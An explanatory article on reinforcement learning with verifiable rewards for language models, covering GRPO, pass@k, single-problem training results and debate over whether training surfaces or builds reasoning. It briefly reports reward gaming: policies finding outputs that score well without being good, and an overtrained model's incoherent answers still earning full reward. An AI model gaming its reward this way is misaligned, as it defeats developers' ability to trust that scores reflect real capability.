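# How reinforcement learning on a single task can generalise when the base model can already reason

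## How reinforcement learning with checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a computer program can check. The model writes an answer to, say, a maths problem, and the program compares the final result with the known solution. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make answers like the ones that passed more likely. AI developers now use RLVR widely to improve models at mathematics and programming. The improvement can generalise, meaning that it extends to problems outside the training set. For example, a model can get better at hundreds of maths problems after training on one. How that can happen depends a good deal on what the model could already do.

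Most public experiments on this question use open models, whose parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) anyone can download. These models mostly have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The largest commercial systems are bigger and may behave differently.

### From base model to reward

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software writes an answer by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time, and RLVR depends on this variation.

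Developers first adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model only continues text and has not been specifically trained to answer questions. But its training text includes textbooks, forum answers and worked solutions, so when it is given a maths problem, it often continues with something that looks like a solution, and sometimes the solution is right.

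Reinforcement learning starts from those occasional successes. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training, and the policy is the model that produces it. A program called the verifier checks the rollout and returns a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The aim of training is to raise the average reward.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on a family of open models. Until then, developers had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The Tulu 3 team replaced it with a simple function. For maths problems, the function extracts the final answer from the rollout and gives a fixed reward if it exactly matches the reference answer, and zero otherwise.

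Such a verifier checks only the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right number through bad reasoning earns full reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesised that human-written reasoning patterns might limit what the model tries. It also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because over a long training run a policy tends to find outputs that score well without being good. It did add a separate format reward for placing the reasoning and the answer inside the designated tags.

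The improvement from RLVR depends on the model it starts from. The Tulu 3 team applied it last, to an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through two rounds of fine-tuning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. DeepSeek-AI skipped the fine-tuning and trained a much larger base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, directly. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a gain that large from a base model raises the question of how much of the ability was already there.

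### One training step

The verifier supplies only a mark. Turning marks into changes in the parameters takes an algorithm, and the usual one in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a surprisingly good answer from an ordinary one. GRPO drops the extra network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same problem and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Each rollout i then gets a score called its advantage:

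A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation (dividing by eight) is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If seven of the eight attempts were correct, each correct one would get about +0.38 and the single failure about −2.65, so the rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value, whether it is a success or a failure.

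GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. It then changes the parameters to make the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable in their context and the tokens of below-average rollouts less probable. This is a crude way to assign credit, because if a correct rollout spends two paragraphs on a wrong approach before recovering, the tokens in those paragraphs get an advantage of +1.73 like all the others. Only averaging over many rollouts separates the useful steps from the incidental ones.

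Two mechanisms keep each step small. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability far from its value at sampling time. A second mechanism, which some teams leave out, penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Training then repeats the cycle many times. DeepSeek-AI's run on its base model took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question.

The model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes careful arithmetic more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others. An update could also make a bad habit more likely on other problems in the same way.

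### When a group gives no signal

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula would then divide zero by zero, and in practice the problem contributes nothing to that training step.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how the signal's strength varies between these extremes. For right-or-wrong rewards with k correct rollouts out of G, they proved that the update is a contrast between the correct and wrong rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. This multiplier is 0.5 for a group of eight split evenly, 0.433 for the group with two correct, and zero for a unanimous group. The proof covers the first update on fresh rollouts and leaves out the two brakes.

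Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is less than 1% on a problem the model solves half the time and 66% on one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. Larger groups reduce this share, but even with 64 attempts, 4.0% of the problems had no correct answer and another 7.2% had no wrong one. *DAPO* (2025) deals with this by sampling extra problems and discarding unanimous groups.

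GRPO can only reinforce correct solutions that the model has itself produced. If the model solves a problem one time in a thousand, less than 1% of groups of eight attempts will contain both correct and incorrect answers. If it never solves the problem, none will. This limit applies only within a single training step. Each step changes the model, so it may later produce solutions that it couldn't produce at the start. Much of the disagreement over RLVR is about how often this happens.

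### Exploration, entropy and temperature

For a group to be mixed, its rollouts must vary. Exploration means sampling varied rollouts, including ones the model is currently unlikely to produce, whereas exploitation means repeating what already works.

Researchers track exploration through policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Entropy at one position in the text is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens, and researchers usually average it over many positions. If two tokens each have a 50% chance, the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.69. If one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it is 0.06, and repeated samples will nearly always have the same token at that position. Entropy is only a proxy for variety in problem-solving methods, since two rollouts can differ in wording on every line and still use the same method.

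Training tends to reduce entropy. GRPO makes successful rollouts more probable, which concentrates probability on fewer outputs and makes the next group of rollouts more alike. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents this loop in a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the fall mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which is consistent with the reinforcement of successful rollouts being the cause. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), too much entropy is also harmful because noise overwhelms the learning signal, so training has to keep entropy within a middle range.

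Developers have some control over how much the model's attempts vary. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a term in the training objective that directly favours higher entropy. A simpler control is the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities when a token is drawn. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. Temperature doesn't change the model's parameters, so it teaches the model nothing by itself, but during training it affects which rollouts the verifier checks.

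### Counting successes over many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of a model's k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, with one attempt per problem.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early 12-billion-parameter programming model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each.

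Drawing exactly k samples and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. With ten samples, two of them correct, and k = 3, there are C(8, 3) = 56 all-wrong selections out of C(10, 3) = 120, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 0.49. The shortcut comes out too low on average, and Chen and colleagues advise against it.

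"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also reports that the best temperature depends on k. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. At a low temperature, a hundred samples are mostly near-copies of the model's most likely answer, so they are only slightly more likely than a single sample to include a correct one.

The ranking of two models can reverse as k grows. For example, model A might solve half the problems on a test with probability 0.5 per attempt and never solve the other half, while model B solves every problem with probability 0.05 per attempt. A then scores 25% on pass@1 and B scores 5%, but on pass@100 A scores about 50% and B about 99%. A is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but B can solve twice as many problems given enough attempts.

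For that reason, researchers use pass@k at large k to estimate coverage, the set of problems a model solves at least once within a stated, large number of attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew up to 1,024 samples per problem to estimate it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model with a high score may still be unable to identify which of its answers is correct, and in mathematics some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

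### What "a single task" can mean

Claims that training on a single task generalises are hard to compare, because researchers use the phrase for at least four different things.

| Meaning | What the training repeats | What would count as generalising |
|---|---|---|
| One problem | The same question in every prompt | Solving other questions, even in the same subject |
| One family of puzzles, or one game | Many instances under the same rules, such as fresh Sudoku grids | Solving other kinds of puzzle, or maths problems |
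| One domain | Thousands of different questions from one field, such as mathematics | Improving in another field, such as programming |
| One environment in classic reinforcement learning | Repeated play in one simulated world, such as Go or an Atari game | Playing a different game |

The gap between the first and third rows is very large. The reinforcement learning in *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and still counts as training on one domain.

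The last row differs from the others because a classic agent often begins with no knowledge, so a Go program of that sort learned everything it can do from playing Go. Language offers vastly more possible moves than Go, and Yue and colleagues argue that without pretraining, a language model would almost never stumble on a rewarded answer. They suspect that pretraining also limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour, since attempts very different from what the base model usually writes are mostly nonsense and earn nothing. They offer this as a possible explanation of their results and did not test it directly. Whether or not they are right, when a language model improves broadly after narrow training, the improvement could come from the training task or from pretraining.

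### Two findings that seem to conflict

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem, and its accuracy on a test of 500 other problems roughly doubled. Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions and found that, given enough attempts per problem, the base models solved as many problems as the trained ones, and often more.

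Both results are surprising, and they are hard to reconcile. The first looks like a model learning a general skill from very little practice, because one question cannot contain the algebra, geometry and number theory that hundreds of others require. The second suggests there was little to learn, since the base model could already produce the correct solutions. A general skill should also let the trained model solve new problems, but the second finding is that it mostly can't. Some of the conflict may come from the different measures, because the first finding is about accuracy on one attempt and the second is about coverage.

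Researchers disagree about whether RLVR does more than bring out reasoning the base model already has. On what may be called the surfacing view, it only makes that reasoning more likely to appear, and training on one problem can be enough. On the building view, it can also combine existing skills into procedures that the base model almost never produces. The two views differ on whether RLVR can help with problems that the base model fails to solve even after a very large number of attempts.

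## What happens when a model is trained on one problem

Wang and colleagues tested how much RLVR training data they could remove before performance suffered, and they got down to a single problem. Their main experiments use Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba's Qwen team had pretrained heavily on mathematical text.

### The experiment

The team drew 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 competition-style maths problems. To choose a single problem for training, they first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each problem in every pass through the data. They then ranked the problems from the most variable accuracy to the least. A problem that the model always or never solves has zero variance and ranks at the bottom. They chose this measure because earlier research had found that RL works better when the rewards vary.

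Wang and colleagues then went back to the original base model and trained it on just one problem. The training software needs at least one prompt for every processor, so they copied the problem until it filled a batch of 128. With eight rollouts per copy, the model made 1,024 attempts at the same question in every step, for up to 2,000 steps. Training on one problem doesn't save computing power and may need more than ordinary training. Choosing the problem this way also requires a run on the full set first.

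The team tested the trained models on six sets of maths questions: MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math (undergraduate science and maths questions). Training on either of two problems, one about wind pressure and one about a circle, gave especially good results.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
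| Wind-pressure problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Circle problem | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| Both | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| All 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

A run on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, the source of MATH500, averaged 36.7%, about the same as the run on two problems.

Small differences in this table mean little. The team saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the six tests, which slightly inflates every trained model's score. The average also weights each test equally, so 30 AIME questions count as much as 675 from OlympiadBench. Neither of these can explain a doubling of the score. But part of the gain comes from the model learning to finish its answers in a form the checker can read, which the base model often failed to do.

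### The wind-pressure problem

The problem that ranked first for variance is school algebra. The pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the product of the sail's area and the cube of the wind's velocity. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The task is to find the velocity that gives a pressure of 32 pounds on 4 square feet.

The solution starts from P = kAV³. The first set of numbers gives 4 = k × 2 × 512, so k = 1/256. The second gives 32 = (1/256) × 4 × V³, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.699. The dataset's reference answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

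The base model can already nearly solve this problem. Wang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from it and found that it usually got as far as the cube root of 2,048. Of its final answers, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70, 6.3% were 12.8, 6.3% were 13, and the rest included 4 and 10.95. The circle problem is harder. It gives three points on a circle and asks for the circle's equation, then for the slope parameter of a line that cuts the circle in a chord of length 4. The base model still found the right value, 4/3, in 21.9% of its attempts.

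GRPO can learn from success rates like these. If 6.3% of rollouts match the reference answer, a group of eight has about a 41% chance of containing at least one match, so roughly 50 of the 128 groups in the first step would give a training signal.

That signal rewarded a rounding error, though. Most of the base model's answers to the wind-pressure problem were correct to one decimal place and earned nothing, while the few that gave 12.8 earned full reward. Changing the reference answer to 12.7 made little difference to the test scores, so the gains on other problems evidently did not come from learning the final digit. They more likely came from changes in how the model writes its solutions.

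### Nearly any problem works

Many problems besides the wind-pressure one produced large gains. Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 14 different problems, and twelve of them raised MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to between 64.0% and 74.4%. (These figures come from the saved version of each model that scored best on MATH500 alone, so they are slightly higher than those in the table above.) Accuracy still rose to 54.0% with a problem whose reference answer was badly wrong and to 45.0% with one that was too hard for the model, even though the model almost never earned a reward on either.

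The variance ranking predicted little about how well training on a problem would work. Training on the problems ranked 1,201st and 1,209th, at the bottom of the list, brought the model to 71.4% and 72.2% on MATH500, while training on those ranked fourth, seventh and eleventh brought it to between 64% and 66%. Wang and colleagues say the ranking is not necessarily the best way to choose a problem. The choice matters, since the best of the twelve problems led to a score ten points higher than the worst, but nobody seems to have a reliable way to predict which problem will work well.

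### Gains after the training problem is solved

A model trained on one problem quickly learns to solve it. On both the wind-pressure and the circle problem, training accuracy levelled off near 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising long afterwards. The average across six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind-pressure problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. They did not see it when they trained on all 1,209 problems. In that run, test accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 steps, although the model had still not mastered the training set.

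Wang and colleagues attribute this to accuracy never quite reaching 100%. The entropy term in their training objective keeps the attempts varied, so the model occasionally fails. GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight correct answers, but a lone failure in a group gets a very large negative advantage. At 99.5% accuracy, about 4% of groups would contain a failure, or about five of the 128 in each step. The team's measurements agree with this account, since the part of the update that comes from rewards stayed above zero after step 100. Without the entropy term, the model improved little after about step 150.

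The delayed improvement resembles grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. Grokking depends heavily on regularisation such as weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with only the reward-based part of the objective. The model reached 71.8% on MATH500, and 71.4% when they added weight decay, so they concluded that the improvement was not grokking.

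The model eventually overfits the training problem, but it still does well on other problems. After about 1,400 steps on the wind-pressure problem, or some 1.4 million attempts, its answers to that problem started to become incoherent. By step 1,860 they were long mixtures of several languages, scraps of program code and the correct calculation. They still earned full reward because they ended in the expected answer. The same version of the model scored 74.0% on MATH500, its best result, and wrote readable solutions there. When asked for the roots of (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³, the base model repeated the word "Highlight" and gave no answer. At step 1,860 the model worked through the equation with the rational root theorem, a method it had not used on that question at step 1,300.

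So the training damaged the model's responses only to the one question it had practised, and improved its performance on others. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have a rigorous explanation for this.

They also looked for signs that the model was checking its own work by counting the answers across the six tests that contained "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate". The base model already used these words sometimes. Training on one problem made them more frequent, especially after about step 1,250, whereas training on all 1,209 problems made them slightly rarer. A word count can't show whether the checking caught any mistakes, and the model trained on all the problems scored about as well without the increase.

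### Transfer to other branches and to science questions

MATH500 sorts its questions into seven branches of mathematics, so gains can be measured in each. Training on either the wind-pressure problem, which is algebra, or the circle problem, which is geometry, improved scores in all seven.

| Branch | Base model | Wind-pressure problem | Circle problem | All 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
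| Algebra | 37.1% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Counting and probability | 31.6% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| Geometry | 39.0% | 56.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| Intermediate algebra | 43.3% | 62.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% |
| Number theory | 24.2% | 79.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Prealgebra | 36.6% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Precalculus | 33.9% | 64.3% | 66.1% | 67.9% |

Training on either problem raised the number theory score by more than 50 points, although neither problem involves number theory. The circle problem gave the best geometry score in the table, but training on a problem from the tested branch is not an advantage in general. Training on one number theory problem brought the number theory score to only 66.1%, while a precalculus problem brought it to 82.3%. That comparison is not quite fair, because the model trained on the number theory problem had much less useful training. It peaked at step 20,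 and the other model peaked at step 1,040.

Wang and colleagues also tested the model on two sets of multiple-choice science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). A typical question asks whether dry, wet, oily or lotion-covered palms produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together. Training on the circle problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easier set and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the harder one. Training on the wind-pressure problem raised it to 52.0% and 32.2%. These gains are modest, and those on the harder set are small enough to treat with caution. Training on all 1,209 maths problems, by contrast, lowered the scores to 42.2% and 29.9%.

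### Other models and another algorithm

The result does not depend on GRPO. Training on the wind-pressure problem with PPO, GRPO's predecessor, raised the six-test average of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 33.8%, compared with 35.4% for the full set. The choice of model matters much more. The table below gives the six-test averages under GRPO. The last column is the gain from the wind-pressure problem divided by the gain from all 1,209 problems.

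| Model | Before training | Wind-pressure problem | All 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 58% |

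Training on one problem nearly matches training on a thousand only for the two base models that specialise in mathematics, and the team used one of those models to select the problem. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, even training on the full set added just 2.3 points, so there was little gain for one problem to match.

Training was also less stable on some of these models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started to get worse before step 200 in almost every setup. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already trained on long worked solutions, got worse after about 100 steps of training on one problem but kept improving for longer on four or sixteen. The table doesn't show these declines because its scores come from the best saved version.

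### Attempts at replication

Other groups have since reproduced the effect on a general-purpose Qwen model, though not in every setting they tested. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with the DAPO algorithm. Training on one problem chosen by the variance method raised MATH500 accuracy from 40.8% to 65.2%, about 80% of the gain from the full training set, which reached 71.0%. Two random selections reached 58.7% and 63.0%, and across their experiments the variance method did not consistently beat random selection.

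The same procedure failed on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on one selected problem lowered MATH500 accuracy from 32.5% to 30.3%, while training on the full set raised it to 38.6%. The model could therefore learn from RLVR, but it needed more than one problem. Wang and colleagues got a better result with their smaller Llama model, although the algorithm and the model version also differed.

Wu and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they ran the same test on logic puzzles. On SynLogic, which has 35 types of puzzle, full training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, but after training on one puzzle the model scored only 0.8%. They also found that a model could learn from a single puzzle if it solved that puzzle at least occasionally before training. It then improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. However, on one family of logic tasks that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct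 already handled fairly well, training on a single example raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 69.2%. Wu and colleagues concluded that one-problem training works where the model is already strong, as measured by pass@k, and mostly fails elsewhere.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable replication in *One Sample to Rule Them All*. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on single maths problems for 140 steps and tested it on mathematics, several sciences and engineering. Training on one prealgebra problem raised the average over all subjects from 6.4% to 29.2%. Training on two larger sets, each with more than 1,000 maths problems, raised it to only 19.5% and 25.0%. Physics rose from 4.4% to 17.4%, chemistry from 4.4% to 12.2% and biology from 5.1% to 51.7%.

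The biology figure is hard to interpret because the untrained model scored only 5.1% on multiple-choice questions. That is worse than guessing and suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. When Li and colleagues put the same prealgebra problem in the prompt as a worked example, without any training, the biology score rose to 40.3%. The worked example raised the mathematics score only from 20.4% to 22.3%, while training raised it to 38.0%. With a geometry problem, the biology score rose to 55.1% but the mathematics score fell to 15.5%.

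Li and colleagues got their best results from a problem that other language models had written. The task is to work out how many photons of violet light would break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA, which combines biology, chemistry and physics. The reference answer is 2, but it should be 3, because by the numbers in the question two photons per molecule supply about 598.5 kilojoules per mole and breaking the bonds takes 600. Training on the problem still helped despite the slightly wrong answer, as it did with the wind-pressure problem.

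Results from fields with less training data give less support to the idea that a handful of problems can replace a thousand. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared training on 32 problems with training on 1,000 in medicine, physics and programming, using two Qwen3 base models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In all nine combinations of model and field, training on 32 problems improved the model, but less than training on 1,000 did. The gap was widest for Llama in medicine, where the average score rose from 33.6% to 44.1% with 32 problems and to 63.9% with 1,000. Policy entropy also fell further with fewer problems, which fits the idea that the model runs out of new approaches.

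Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared RL papers in 2025, including the one-problem paper, and compared the reported scores of the untrained models with official or standardised ones. In most of the papers, the reported starting scores were much too low, which makes the gain from training look larger than it is. This raises doubt about how much of the improvement is new reasoning, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison between training on one problem and on 1,209, since both runs started from the same model and used the same tests.

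### How Wang and colleagues read the result

Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model could already reason, and that exploration on a very small amount of data is enough to bring that ability out. Their main argument is that a single example provides almost no new knowledge, so if training on it doubles accuracy on hundreds of other problems, the knowledge needed to solve them must have come from pretraining. They see Yue and colleagues' findings on repeated attempts as further support.

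Much of the evidence fits the idea that training on one problem draws out reasoning the base model already has. Before training, the model could nearly solve the problem, and its answers contained the rechecking words. Almost any problem it could sometimes solve worked for training. The failures that Wu and colleagues found also fit, since they were on tasks where the base model was weak.

However, the argument is stronger for knowledge than for skill. One problem contains very little information, but more than a million scored attempts at it give the model a lot of practice, which could in principle teach it to combine things it knows in new ways. The test scores can't show whether this happened, because they measure accuracy on a single attempt rather than coverage, the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts.

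## The case that training surfaces reasoning the base model already has

If RLVR taught a model new ways to reason, the trained model should solve some problems that its base model never solves, however many times it tries. Yue and colleagues looked for such problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning and found very few. Their measurements of coverage are the main evidence for the surfacing view.

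### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues ran the mathematics tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 7B, 14B and 32B base versions of Qwen2.5. They took most of the trained versions from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models that another group had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They added Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B because both did well on AIME 2024. For programming they tested 7B and 14B models, and for visual reasoning they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry questions. In programming and visual reasoning, the starting model had already had some fine-tuning, because RLVR on a raw base model tends to be unstable there.

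Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. The team used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits the choice of each token to the most probable ones that together make up 95% of the probability. They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the larger maths tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 questions.

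The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models' scores rose faster with more attempts and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained model's lead of nearly 30 points eventually disappeared. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. The programming result matters because a program has to pass every unit test, which is almost impossible by luck.

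To check whether the models were reaching correct answers in mathematics by luck, the team read some of the solutions. From GSM8K, they picked questions that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the hardest AIME questions, excluding those that were easily guessable, the base model had a sound solution for at least five of the seven it solved, and the trained model for four of six.

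Deciding whether a solution's reasoning is sound can be hard. One AIME question asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. In a solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct, Qwen2.5-7B twice reaches an impossible equation, writes that there must be an error, and starts again. It then reaches the right answer, 73, by a correct method but with two arithmetic errors that cancel out. It adds up the four groups of owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

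These are small models, but in slides for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Yue and colleagues report that their conclusion also held in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, which was close to the best reasoning models of mid-2025.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

A test with only two problems can produce crossing curves. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 60% and lowers B to 0%. If p is the success rate on one attempt, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The score is the average of this chance over the two problems.

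| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 24.3% | 50.0% |
| 32 | 64.1% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is more than eight times as accurate as the base model on one attempt. However, it can never score above 50% because it can no longer solve B, and the base model overtakes it at 21 attempts. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also explain this crossing as success rates moving towards the extremes, although they hold the building view.

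Yue and colleagues found that RLVR increased the number of Minerva problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly every time and reduced the number it solved only occasionally, but it also increased the number the model never solved.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others. With GRPO, coverage kept falling as training went on.

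| Training steps | Accuracy on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. The next 300 steps added 3.2 points of accuracy but lowered coverage by 4.4 points. Lower policy entropy explains part of the drop in coverage. When the team raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, coverage improved a little but stayed below the base model's.

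The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues ran the same experiment with PPO, GRPO, DAPO, RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++. Accuracy on the 821 test problems ended between 23.8% and 28.1%, more than 40 points below the 69.1% of problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts. If the surfacing view is right, that gap is ability that the base model already has but that none of the six methods made reliable.

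The base model didn't always score higher than the trained models in these runs. Three of the six trained models matched or slightly beat it on the test problems at 256 attempts, and all six beat it on MATH500, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against its 96.2%. These differences are tiny, and a test on which every model scores above 96% can't distinguish them well. The safer conclusion is that RLVR left coverage about the same at first and reduced it when training continued.

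In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found much the same with far more attempts. They took models that other groups had trained, combined a range of tests, and compared the number of problems each model solved at least once before RLVR with the number after.

| Model after RLVR | Largest number of attempts | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 256 | 761 | 83 | 104 |
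| Skywork-OR1-7B | 8,192 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 4,096 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 4,096 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses exceed gains in every row. Some of these changes are noise, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may well miss it the next time, and a difference as small as 16 against 23 could be chance. The starting models had also already been fine-tuned, in most cases on long worked solutions, so they were not raw base models. Still, the gains are few, and a method that regularly taught new kinds of reasoning should have produced more.

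### Whether the trained model's solutions are new

Coverage measures only which problems a model solves. A trained model could solve the same problems in new ways, so Yue and colleagues also examined the solutions.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of the programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which the base model had not solved.

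They then measured how surprising the trained model's solutions were to the base model. The measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the solution and p_t is the probability the base model gives to token t. A perplexity of 2 means that the base model gave the tokens a geometric average probability of one half, and lower perplexity means more predictable text. For two AIME problems, the team drew 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version. The trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's most predictable ones, so the trained model mostly wrote the kind of solution the base model already favoured.

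That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because it covers only two problems and perplexity is an average over all the tokens. A new idea in otherwise ordinary text would barely change the perplexity. For example, if a solution has 1,000 tokens and one of them is a decisive step to which the base model gave a chance of 1 in 10,000, that step raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

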